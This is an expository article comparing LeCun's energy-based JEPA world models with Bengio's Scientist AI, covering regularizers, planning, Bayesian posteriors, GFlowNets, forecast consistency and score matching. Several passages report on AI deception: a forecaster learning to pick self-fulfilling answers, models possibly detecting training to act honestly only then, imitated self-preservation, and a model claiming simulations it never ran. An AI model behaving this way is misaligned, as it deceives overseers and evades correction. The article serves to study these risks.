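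If four images all have the two-dimensional encoding (0, 0), then V = 1. If two are at (1, 1) and two at (−1, −1), each component varies enough, so V = 0, but the second component repeats the first, so C = 1. If the four encodings are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), V and C are both 0.

But covariance only detects linear dependence. One component could be a function of another, such as its square, and still have zero covariance with it. VICReg tries to deal with this by using another network to expand the encodings before measuring covariance. The underlying difficulty, which LeCun acknowledges, is that researchers have only upper bounds on how much information an encoding contains. Raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the information increases.

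LeJEPA replaces V and C with a test of the whole distribution. It pushes the encodings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Comparing distributions directly is hard in many dimensions, so the regularizer, SIGReg, projects the encodings onto random directions and tests each projection separately:

L = (1 − λ) × (prediction error) + λ × SIGReg

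SIGReg = average over directions u of ∫ |φ_u(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

The function φ_u(t) is the average of exp(it(u·s)) over the encodings s in the batch. It is the characteristic function of the projection u·s, so it determines the projection's distribution. A standard Gaussian has the characteristic function exp(−t²/2). The weight w(t) keeps the integral finite. If every encoding is at zero, φ_u(t) equals 1 for all t, which differs from the Gaussian value by about 0.39 at t = 1. The penalty for a collapsed encoder is therefore positive in every direction.

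Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under certain conditions, an isotropic Gaussian distribution of encodings minimizes the expected error of simple predictors later trained on them for unknown tasks. A linear classifier on top of a large LeJEPA encoder reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. The Gaussian that LeJEPA relies on is a normalized probability distribution, but it describes the encodings of the whole dataset. It doesn't give the probability of a particular future given the present.

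Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute that the training reaches its target. They report that the encodings LeJEPA learns are not isotropic in practice, and argue that the target conflicts with the prediction term. In an isotropic Gaussian, an encoding's length is independent of its direction, but reducing the prediction error makes the two dependent. Their own regularizer drops the independence requirement and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This undermines the claim that LeJEPA produces optimal encodings more than the claim that it prevents collapse, since its encodings were still useful.

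### Planning as a search

A trained JEPA can predict the results of actions that nobody has taken yet. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, uses this for planning. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the encoding that follows from each action in turn. A cost module then scores the predicted states, and the actor adjusts the sequence to reduce the total:

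minimize Σ_t C(s_t) over a_0, …, a_{T−1}, where s_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t)

The costs can include guardrail terms for safety. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can follow the slope of the cost to find better actions. It carries out the first action or the first few and then plans again, as in model-predictive control, a standard engineering method. LeCun's paper also calls the cost an "energy", but the cost measures how undesirable a state is, whereas a JEPA's prediction error measures how implausible it is, and a disastrous state can be entirely plausible.

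*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this approach to real robots. The researchers first trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video, without any information about actions. They then added a predictor that takes actions into account, trained on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video from the Droid dataset. Given an image of the goal, the system could plan how to pick up and place objects with Franka robot arms in two laboratories, without further training.

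Planning towards an image of the goal requires no probabilities. The system only has to find actions whose predicted result is close to the encoding of the goal, so the experiment supports LeCun's claim that a ranking is enough for choosing actions. But dropping an object in a laboratory does little harm, and picking and placing doesn't test whether such distances could measure an action's risk. The encoder's training differs from the methods above. LeCun lists the V-JEPA models under distillation, in which one network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and he says that researchers don't completely understand why distillation works.

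### How LeCun would represent uncertainty

LeCun thinks a world model can give up normalized probabilities and still account for uncertainty. In his 2022 paper, he calls the ability to represent several possible futures a key issue for world models, especially when other agents are involved. The encoders remove some of the uncertainty by dropping unpredictable details, and the latent variable z represents the rest. According to his 2025 talk, a planner can either go through a set of values for z or sample them from a prior, and then plan for the worst case or the average case.

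These options need different amounts of information. Suppose a robot wants to cross an aisle while a forklift approaches. Crossing now carries a penalty of 1 if the forklift turns left and 10 if it turns right, while waiting carries a penalty of 4 either way. A robot that plans for the worst case waits, and its model only has to show that both turns are possible. A robot that plans for the average case should cross if the probability of a left turn is above two thirds. It therefore needs a probability for each value of z, and Dawid and LeCun agree that drawing z from a distribution makes the model probabilistic. A distribution over z is much easier to model than one over video, since z may have only a few values. Planning for the worst case avoids probabilities but can make a robot useless, because almost any action could end badly for some value of z.

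The model can also be wrong about which futures are possible. LeCun told Manyika that future AI systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, as humans can. They could then try actions whose results they are unsure of and correct the model if it is wrong. He compared this to infants throwing toys from a high chair to see whether they fall.

Much of this is still a research programme. In September 2025, LeCun listed JEPAs with latent variables, planning under uncertainty and "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" among the problems to solve. The last is particularly relevant to safety, because a planner that searches for the lowest predicted cost may pick an action because the model underestimates its cost.

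## Bengio's case for explicit posteriors

Bengio's main concern is the last problem on LeCun's list, a model that underestimates the harm an action would do. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he argues that a model trained to settle on a single explanation of its data will sometimes make this mistake, and with full confidence.

### Theories that fit equally well

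Suppose a factory has always run a robot arm slowly and behind a closed gate, and the arm has never injured anyone. One theory is that the low speed prevents injuries, and another is that the gate does. Both theories fit the records perfectly and would still do so after ten more years of the same routine. The manager now wants to leave the gate open and keep the speed low. The probability of an injury would be 0 if the speed theory is right and 0.4 if the gate theory is right.

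According to Bengio, maximum likelihood training will probably pick one such theory and ignore the other. Either theory maximizes the likelihood, and so does any mixture of the two, so the objective doesn't favour keeping both. A neural network that happens to learn the speed theory will predict no risk. Bengio makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. More data doesn't always help, because different causal diagrams can imply the same observations but different results if somebody intervenes.

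This argument against committing to one theory applies whether the model outputs energies or probabilities. Language models output normalized probabilities for the next word, yet Bengio thinks their training objective leads to confidently wrong answers.

A Bayesian keeps both theories. Each theory H gets a posterior weight P(H|D), and the forecast is the weighted average of what the theories predict for an action a:

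P(harm|a, D) = Σ_H P(H|D) × P(harm|a, H)

If the two theories have equal posterior weight, the probability of an injury is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This number is wrong whichever theory is true, but it is the best forecast for someone who doesn't know which one is. Given those weights, its expected Brier score is 0.16, against 0.20 for a forecast of either 0 or 0.4. A forecast of 0 also has an infinite expected logarithmic score.

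New evidence also changes the posterior average. Suppose the factory tests the open gate five times with a dummy in place of a worker, and the arm never hits it. This result had a probability of 1 under the speed theory and about 0.08 (0.6 to the fifth power) under the gate theory. The gate theory's weight therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.07, and the forecast drops from 0.2 to 0.03.

The equal weights were an assumption. Bengio instead suggests a prior proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of a theory's description in some language, such as a programming language. If the gate theory takes three more bits to describe than the speed theory, its prior is one eighth as large. Both theories fit the records equally well, so the posterior keeps this ratio and the forecast is only 0.04. More records of the same routine would never change the ratio. The prior therefore matters most in the cases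 that motivate Bengio's argument, and it depends on the language chosen to describe the theories.

### Claims and facts

Averaging over theories doesn't help if the theories are about what people write. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and twelve co-authors, argues that even carefully calibrated inference doesn't prevent an AI from being deceptive or biased. A model that predicts text learns how likely someone is to write "AI will never surpass humans", which differs from how likely the statement is to be true. It may also imitate the goals of the people who wrote its training data, including self-preservation.

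Bengio and colleagues' design tries to keep the two questions separate. The Predictor works with true-or-false statements called statement variables, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is not a statement variable, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. Q(y|x) is the Predictor's answer for a statement y in a context x, and P_n(y|x) is the posterior probability, where n is the number of records in the training data.

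Before training, a step called contextualization turns every source into such statements. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven theorems become plain facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody made a claim, with the author, venue and date. If someone writes on a flat-earth website that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, the data will contain the true statement that this person wrote it there.

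What we can infer from a claim depends on who makes it. Suppose a manufacturer would write "the arm is safe with the gate open" with probability 0.9 if this is true and 0.6 if it is false, while an independent inspector would write it with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If we initially think there is a 50% chance that the arm is safe, the manufacturer's claim raises that to 60%, and the inspector's claim would instead raise it to 90%. A model that only predicts text could predict both claims perfectly without representing whether the arm is safe.

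In most cases the data never show whether a claim is true. The design therefore uses latent statements, which don't appear in the data but may explain them. Whenever a record states that someone claimed X, the system must consider "X is true" as part of the explanation. One fact can explain many claims. For example, if a drug works, that explains why patients, doctors and researchers report that it does in several languages. Bengio and colleagues expect such explanations to dominate the posterior because they are more compact than a separate explanation for each claim.

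But the variable labelled "X is true" could also come to mean "most experts believe X", which would explain many of the same claims. The two meanings differ only when experts are wrong, so, as in the gate problem, two readings fit the same records. Bengio and colleagues treat the intended reading as an assumption that experiments should test. They suggest checking whether the answers stay the same when statements are paraphrased or translated, and whether they are consistent when statements contradict each other. A Predictor that had learned what experts believe might still pass many of these checks, so the most informative tests would be cases where measurements contradict expert opinion.

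### Training towards the posterior

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else:

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q ≠ P_n

A strictly proper score also has a unique minimum, but averaging it over the factory's records would not be enough. Nobody has ever opened the gate, so a score computed from the records alone can't penalize a forecast of 0 for that case. J must penalize that forecast, because the posterior probability is 0.2. To do so, it has to account for whether the Predictor's answers are consistent with each other and with the prior.

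A second model, the Explainer, helps with this by proposing latent statements that are relevant to a query. For the question about the open gate, it might propose z = "the gate is what prevents injuries". The Predictor supplies all the probabilities, and the system averages over the two possibilities:

Q(z) × Q(injury|z) + Q(not z) × Q(injury|not z) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2

When there are many latent statements, the system samples their truth values instead of going through every combination. If the Predictor's direct answer to the same question is 0.02, at least one of its probabilities must be wrong, and training can correct the inconsistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that without such agreement, a predictor's answer depends on how one breaks down the question. The proposed statements also let a human see what an answer relies on, but they are only useful if the Explainer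 includes the gate among them.

### Honesty

Bengio and colleagues define honesty in a way that excludes answers chosen for their effects. But a system can learn to choose answers this way even if its developers reward only accuracy.

Suppose a predictor announces that a bank will almost certainly fail, so customers withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. If it instead announces a low risk, customers leave their money in the bank and the probability is 0.05. Either forecast would be accurate once published. An accurate forecast p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.010 for the alarming forecast and 0.048 for the reassuring one. Lower scores are better, so developers who trained the predictor on the Brier scores of its published forecasts would be training it to make the bank fail, even though the Brier score is strictly proper.

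Bengio and colleagues avoid this by requiring "consequence-invariant" training, in which the Predictor learns from a fixed dataset and the effects of its published answers never feed back into the same training run. The Predictor can still learn to predict what each announcement would do. Separate code called the scaffold, which people can audit, chooses between the announcements. It could, for instance, pick the one with the lower predicted harm.

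The paper proves that the posterior is consequence-invariant. Roughly, if one relabels future events without changing the prior or the past, the posterior gives the relabelled events the same probabilities as the originals. A partly trained Predictor may lack this property, because its errors can favour one outcome over another by chance. The authors therefore require consequence invariance only of the training process, and concede that it is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour.

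### Epistemic caution

Epistemic caution concerns answers that are much more confident than the posterior. For a chosen number ρ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a query if either of these holds:

Q(y|x) < ρ/2 while P_n(y|x) > ρ

Q(y|x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n(y|x) < 1 − ρ

With ρ = 0.1, an answer below 5% is a failure if the posterior probability is above 10%. The posterior probability for the open gate is 20%, so an answer of 1% would be a failure, but an answer of 6% would not, even though it understates the risk by a factor of three. Detecting errors about smaller risks requires a smaller ρ. With ρ = 0.002, an answer below 0.1% is a failure if the posterior probability is above 0.2%.

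Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the queries it receives in use goes to zero as training continues. This definition still allows some failures after any finite amount of training. One failure in a million queries may be acceptable for weather forecasts, but not if the failed query is about a catastrophe. A Predictor that reproduces a confident but mistaken posterior also counts as cautious.

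### What the paper proves and assumes

The proof that the Predictor becomes epistemically cautious takes only a few lines. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and P_n, and by assumption, gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare among users' queries as training continues. The paper doesn't show that a real training run would behave this way, which is the difficult part. Its main safety theorem, which bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, also follows by simple algebra from the assumption that training doesn't strongly favour dangerous Predictors.

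The argument also assumes that at least one of the causal models under consideration is correct. The paper defends this assumption by allowing any computer program as a model. The data must be informative and must not have been selected to steer the Predictor's effects. Finally, the same causal mechanisms must govern the past and the future.

The paper contains no completed implementation. It lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm that meets them. It sets conditions for J without settling on a formula, and it leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work. The paper is therefore best read as a specification, with an argument that a system meeting it would be accurate and safe.

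### GFlowNets

Computing an exact posterior requires a sum over all theories, which GFlowNets avoid. Bengio's group began using them to sample causal diagrams in 2022, and Bengio and colleagues cite that work as an early implementation.

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step. To build a causal diagram, it starts with no arrows and at each step either adds an arrow or stops. Each finished diagram G has a score R(G) = P(D|G)P(G), which equals exp(−E) for the energy defined earlier. The network should produce each diagram with probability R(G)/Z, even though nobody has computed Z.

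Suppose that in the factory there are two possible arrows, one from speed to injuries and one from the gate to injuries. The scores, up to a common factor, might be:

| Arrows in the diagram | Score | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 |
| Speed only | 4 | 0.4 |
| Gate only | 4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1 | 0.1 |

The most common training method uses the trajectory-balance equation, which Nikolay Malkin and colleagues introduced in 2022. It must hold for every route τ from the empty diagram to a finished diagram G:

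Z × P_F(τ) = R(G) × P_B(τ)

P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes this route, including the decision to stop at the end. P_B(τ) is the probability of following the route backwards from G by removing arrows. P_B(τ) is needed because several routes can lead to the same diagram.

One route adds the speed arrow and then the gate arrow. If we are equally likely to remove either arrow first, the right side is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. On the left, Z is 10, and a fully trained network adds the speed arrow first with probability 0.45 and then the gate arrow with probability 1/9, which gives 10 × 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.5. The route that adds the arrows in the opposite order has the same probability, 0.05, so the network produces the diagram with both arrows 10% of the time, as it should.

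During training, the network treats Z as one more number to learn and minimizes the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

L(τ) = (ln Z + ln P_F(τ) − ln R(G) − ln P_B(τ))²

If the equation holds for every route, we can add up both sides over all routes. The forward probabilities sum to one, which leaves Z on the left. The backward probabilities for each diagram also sum to one, which leaves the sum of all the scores on the right. The learned Z must therefore be the true normalizing constant. Bengio's programme thus uses energies in training but requires probabilities as output. LeCun's objection that Z is too hard to compute is weaker here, provided that we can build the objects in steps and calculate their scores.

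The equation must hold for every route, but training checks only some of them. If the network never adds the gate arrow, it can still satisfy the equation exactly on every route it takes, with Z = 5 and probabilities of 0.2 for no arrows and 0.8 for the speed arrow. Its training loss is then zero, even though it has missed half of the posterior, including the theory that predicts injuries.

Bengio calls this a missing mode and considers it the most serious error, because drawing more samples from the same network doesn't reveal it. He is less worried about spurious modes, which are implausible theories that the network treats as plausible, since they might only make the system too careful. That is true if the system rejects an action whenever any plausible theory predicts major harm, as he proposes in the same essay, but not if it averages the theories' predictions. If a spurious theory that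 predicts no harm took half of the weight, the forecast for the open gate would drop from 0.2 to 0.1.

Bengio suggests also sampling theories from a more exploratory model to find missing modes. Trajectory balance allows this because the equation applies to any route, regardless of which model sampled it. He also wants the system to consider every theory in the scientific literature. These theories would have a relatively high prior because one can describe them briefly by citing them. The system might then miss only theories that humans have missed too. This would protect against known dangers, but not against dangers that nobody has thought of.

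### LawZero's work so far

Bengio has become more confident in this approach. In an interview with *Fortune*, reported in January 2026 by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he recalled feeling desperate three years earlier and said he was now convinced that it is possible to build AI systems without hidden goals. When LawZero released the paper in July, he described the planned system as one that "mechanically applies the scientific method". LawZero's accompanying statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is more guarded, and presents the paper as a formal case that depends on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI.

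LawZero's near-term plans are more modest than the full design. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says AI has advanced faster than he expected, so LawZero has turned to goals that could have an impact sooner. It now wants to show that there is a way to train AI systems without leading them, almost systematically, to cheat on their tasks and hide it.

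Fine-tuning a pretrained language model to make the Predictor would be quicker but may weaken the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained model, because such models have learned from uncontextualized text. They do think that fine-tuning one with their objective could provide evidence about the approach. If LawZero built its first guardrail this way, the paper's guarantees would not automatically apply to it.

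One experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page bears on honesty, though it used existing language models instead of the Predictor. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues took models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and, at one sentence of a text, either masked some of the internal activations or added random noise. They then asked the models to identify the sentence, and the models often did so with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use this kind of masking during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to tell from it that it is being trained. A model that can tell might behave honestly only during training.

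## The cost of normalizing over yes-or-no questions and over whole observations

LeCun objects that nobody can compute the normalizing constant Z for video, while Bengio wants a predictor that outputs explicit probabilities. These positions are compatible because they concern sums of very different sizes.

### From two terms to 10^29,592

The Predictor of Bengio and colleagues only answers yes-or-no questions, so Z has two terms and the Gibbs formula reduces to the logistic function:

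p(yes|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(E_no − E_yes)))

Only the difference between the two energies matters. The paper suggests working during training with logits, which are this difference multiplied by β. We can therefore treat the Predictor as an energy-based model whose normalizing constant is trivial to compute.

A language model normalizes over its vocabulary, which may require summing 10,000 terms for each word. Normalizing over every possible 64 by 64 colour image requires summing about 10^29,592 terms, or computing an integral if the pixel values are continuous.

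LeCun and Huang insist in their slides that one should "never, ever, EVER have to normalize anything over X", where X is the input, such as a photograph. A model that predicts a photograph's label only has to normalize over the labels. A model that predicts video can't avoid normalizing over whole images this way, because the next frame is itself the answer. Bengio's Predictor only has to normalize over yes and no, however complicated the context x is.

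However, the energy of "no" still has to account for the large sum. In the cup example, "the cup doesn't fall" covers two outcomes, with energies of 1 and 2. To get the right probability of a fall, the energy of "no" has to be −ln(0.368 + 0.135) ≈ 0.69. The logistic function then gives 1/(1 + exp(4 − 0.69)) ≈ 0.035, as before. In the real world, "no" covers every possible future in which the cup doesn't fall. Nobody computes that sum, so the network has to learn its result from data.

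### Autoregressive models and energies of whole texts

Language models replace a large sum with a learned number in the same way. Suppose all texts have two words, and an energy-based model gives the four possible texts these values of exp(−E):

| Text | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cup falls | 1 | 0.1 |
| cup stays | 5 | 0.5 |
| plate falls | 2 | 0.2 |
| plate stays | 2 | 0.2 |

An autoregressive model can represent the same distribution. It gives "cup" a probability of 0.6 and then "falls" a probability of 1/6, so "cup falls" has a probability of 0.1. But the 0.6 is the sum of the probabilities of both texts that begin with "cup", so even the first word's probability depends on every way the text could continue. In a 20-word text with a vocabulary of 10,000, each first word has 10^76 possible continuations.

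*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an autoregressive model as an energy-based model split into one-word steps. The exact probabilities for each step would take too much computation, so the model uses probabilities that a network has learned instead. Training on the next word is still exact maximum likelihood, and the probabilities of whole texts remain normalized, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out. However, the model gives up the global energy, a single function that scores the whole text at once.

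In the draft blog post *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) compares normalizing word by word to paying a debt in instalments, with one small sum per word instead of a single vast sum over all texts. LeCun objects to the word-by-word approach for a different reason. If each word has an independent chance ε of taking the text irreparably off course, a text of T words stays on course with probability (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 1%, this is 37% for 100 words and 0.004% for 1,000. Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts the assumptions, because a system that checks its work can go back and correct a mistake.

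Some researchers have tried to recover an energy from autoregressive models. Normalizing discards the overall level of a network's raw scores for the next token (a word or part of a word), so this level can carry other information. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses it to define an energy and reports more coherent output on two language tasks and one vision task. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) instead reads the level from an existing model, taking −ln Z for each token as a measure of uncertainty. In a puzzle game, this measure correlated with how much the model's rewards varied (0.54), but only for the tokens that specified its actions.

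Reinforcement learning also leads to energies over whole texts. Suppose developers train a language model p₀ to maximize a reward r(x) for its answer x, with a penalty for moving away from p₀. The best result is the distribution p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βr(x)) / Z, where β is larger if the penalty is weaker and Z sums over all possible answers. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) analyses tuned models from this perspective. Training can move the model towards this distribution without computing Z.

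A model can also normalize over images one step at a time. *Mirai* (2026) describes image generators that turn a picture into a sequence of tokens from a learned visual vocabulary and then predict one token at a time. In principle, a model could do the same with raw pixels. A 64 by 64 colour image consists of 98,304 bits, so a model could normalize over all possible images by predicting the answers to 98,304 yes-or-no questions in a row. The number of possible images is therefore not a decisive obstacle, and LeCun's stronger point is that such models don't work well enough for video. *Mirai* partly supports him, noting that predicting each token only from the earlier ones gives the model local feedback, which can slow down training and make the image less coherent as a whole.

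A model of this kind also doesn't directly give the probability that the cup will fall. To estimate it, one would have to generate many videos and count how many show the cup falling.

### Answers that contradict each other

Asking the question directly avoids this work, but separate answers may contradict each other. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 4% to "the cup falls" and 6% to "the cup falls and breaks". Each answer is normalized, since the remaining 96% or 94% goes to "no". But they can't both be right, because the cup falls in every future in which it falls and breaks. A guardrail with a limit of 5% would let the robot move based on the first answer but stop it based on the second.

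A joint distribution makes such contradictions impossible. For two statements it has four entries, one for each combination of true and false, and the probability of each statement is a sum of entries. For 300 statements it has 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90. A more compact way to specify it is to put the statements in a fixed order and predict each from those before it, as a language model does with words. But then the probability of the last statement alone is a sum over 2^299 combinations of the others. Checking whether a list of separate answers fits any joint distribution is also NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case quickly.

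Bengio and colleagues aim for a posterior that is a joint distribution over all statements, but they concede that the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". They describe the Explainer as a way to save computation. It can order the latent statements it proposes, so that the Predictor's probabilities for them form a small autoregressive model. The system samples from this model to get an average forecast.

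The accuracy of such an average depends on the number of samples, not the number of combinations. For the open factory gate, each sample gives a forecast of either 0 or 0.4, so the average of 100 samples has a standard error of 0.02 around the right answer of 0.2. Sampling works less well for unlikely theories. If the gate theory had a posterior weight of 0.1%, 100 samples would miss it about 90% of the time, and the forecast would then be zero. Answers to two related queries can still conflict, because the Explainer may pick different latent statements for each.

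The paper claims that one could recover a language model's predictions by asking, for each word in the vocabulary, whether the text continues with it. The exact posterior would give probabilities that add up to one, but the Predictor's 10,000 separate answers might add up to 0.9 or 1.3. The sum over the vocabulary therefore returns as a condition the answers should satisfy, and the two-term formula does not enforce it.

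### How consistent current forecasts are

Nobody has yet published tests of a completed Predictor, but existing language models also answer yes-or-no questions with probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions about future events from a benchmark called ForecastBench. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum had a mean squared error of 0.047, which is a typical miss of about 0.22. For the sets of alternatives, the typical miss was about 0.47.

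The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them. To get a probability, they divided the model's probability of the token "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no", which is the two-term normalization again. They compared this with several other methods:

| Method | Brier score | Totals that should equal 1 | Order of nested events |
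|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two columns give the change in the size of the violations. Negative numbers are better in every column. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, made the forecasts less consistent. The untrained language model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate.

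Replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent ones is guaranteed to lower the sum of their Brier scores, whatever happens. In an example from the paper, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. The sum falls from 0.61 to 0.605 if the candidate wins by 5% or more, from 0.61 to 0.505 if the margin is between 1% and 5%, and from 0.41 to 0.405 otherwise. But one of the two forecasts can still get worse. If the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, the change would make the first forecast wrong when it had been right. The experiment measured accuracy only on the original questions, so the guarantee didn't apply. Most of the trained model's advantage came from the written reasoning, and without it the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Consistency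 alone therefore adds little accuracy, though inconsistency does show that something is wrong with the forecasts.

Many contradictions arise because the model answers each question separately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) counted answers as inconsistent if someone could bet against them and profit whatever the outcome. For example, if a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, bets on both at those odds cost 1.10 in total and return exactly 1. They tested three models on 30 groups of questions. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the groups were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they were asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4.

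The Predictor in Bengio's design keeps no memory between queries, which Bengio and colleagues count as a protection against strategies that depend on memory. But this also means that it answers each question as if in a separate conversation. It can't use earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, so the consistency has to come from training.

Filbry and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a fully specified prior and set of likelihoods for eight fictional classes of protein and asked for the posterior. When the likelihoods required an integral with no simple solution, the model reported the results of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a sampling program and came close to the correct posterior. Averaging over samples can work well if somebody has written down the theories and their probabilities, but the Predictor would also have to learn these.

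Training a model to give calibrated yes-or-no answers seems to make its probabilities more consistent, but not enough to make them add up correctly. Much like the Predictor, TypeSafe's commercial model Jev reads a description of a situation and returns a probability for a stated question. Li, He and Li (2026) tested it in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the average error was 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first token. With the first-token method, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, which is a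 small version of the vocabulary problem.

Calibration tests could miss all of this because they usually cover only one form of each question. Li and colleagues compared answers with each other, so they didn't need the correct labels.

Some contradictions have become rare. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested on 50 items whether models rate "A and B" as more likely than A. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. But when the probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity changes, all five models got the order wrong about 28% to 33% of the time. Passing one well-known test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the others. Exact consistency is even less common. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), at most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four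 constraints on conditional beliefs, although the tolerance was so strict (10^−8) that harmless deviations counted as failures.

It is unclear how well training can fix this. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten kinds of check to older models and found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks. But adjusting forecasts to pass particular checks didn't improve their accuracy or their results on other checks. This is a concern for Bengio's training objective, which is supposed to be zero only at the exact posterior, because penalizing a few kinds of contradiction may remove only those. More encouragingly, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced contradictions even though nobody had targeted them.

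### Where the two still disagree

LeCun's and Bengio's positions on whether Z can be computed are largely compatible. LeCun can be right that normalizing over video frames is hopeless, since Bengio's Predictor normalizes only over "yes" and "no". One could even train such a predictor on a JEPA's encodings.

They still differ in how they learn from observations, because Bayes' rule compares theories by the probability each gives to the data. Suppose a robot pushes a cup ten times and the cup stays upright every time. One theory gives this outcome an energy of 0.1 and the other two possible outcomes much higher energies, so its probability is about 0.9. Another theory gives all three outcomes an energy of 0. Judged by energy alone, the second theory fits better because 0 is lower than 0.1, even though it favours no outcome. Normalizing over the possible observations penalizes this vagueness.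 The second theory then gives each outcome a probability of one third, and the ten pushes favour the first theory by a factor of about 20,000.

In Bengio's design, the observations are statements, and a theory can build up the probability of a written record word by word. If the Predictor had to learn directly from raw video, each theory would need a probability for whole frames, and LeCun's objection would apply again. LeCun's regularized training also penalizes vagueness without computing Z, but it trains a single model and doesn't produce the weights Bengio needs to average over several theories.

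## Scoring rules that need no normalizing constant

Comparing theories by how well they predicted the data requires normalized probabilities, but training a single model to match the data distribution may not. The logarithmic score of an energy-based model includes ln Z, the log of its normalizing constant, which nobody can compute for video. Statisticians have found other strictly proper scoring rules that do not depend on Z.

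### The Hyvärinen score

With β = 1, the log-density of an outcome y is −E(x,y) − ln Z(x). Z(x) is the same for every y, so it disappears when we differentiate with respect to y:

∇ ln p(y|x) = −∇E(x,y)

The log-density gradient of an energy model is therefore just the downhill slope of its energy. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed training a model so that this gradient matches that of the distribution behind the data. His method, score matching, minimizes a quantity called the Fisher divergence. Leaving out x for brevity, and writing p for the data's distribution, it is:

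J = ½ ∫ p(y) ‖∇ ln p(y) + ∇E(y)‖² dy

We don't know ∇ ln p, but Hyvärinen showed that we don't need it. Expanding the square gives three terms:

1. ½‖∇ ln p‖² doesn't depend on the model, so we can ignore it.
2. ½‖∇E‖² depends only on the model, and we can average it over the data.
3. The cross term is ∫ p ∇ ln p · ∇E dy. Since p ∇ ln p = ∇p, it equals ∫ ∇p · ∇E dy. Integration by parts turns this into −∫ p ΔE dy, provided that p∇E vanishes at the boundary.

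ΔE is the Laplacian of E, the sum of its second derivatives with respect to each component of y. What remains is the average over the data of the Hyvärinen score:

S(y) = ½‖∇E(y)‖² − ΔE(y)

Lower scores are better. The first term penalizes a model if the observed outcome lies on a steep slope of the energy, and the second rewards the model if the energy curves upwards around the outcome, as it does at the bottom of a valley.

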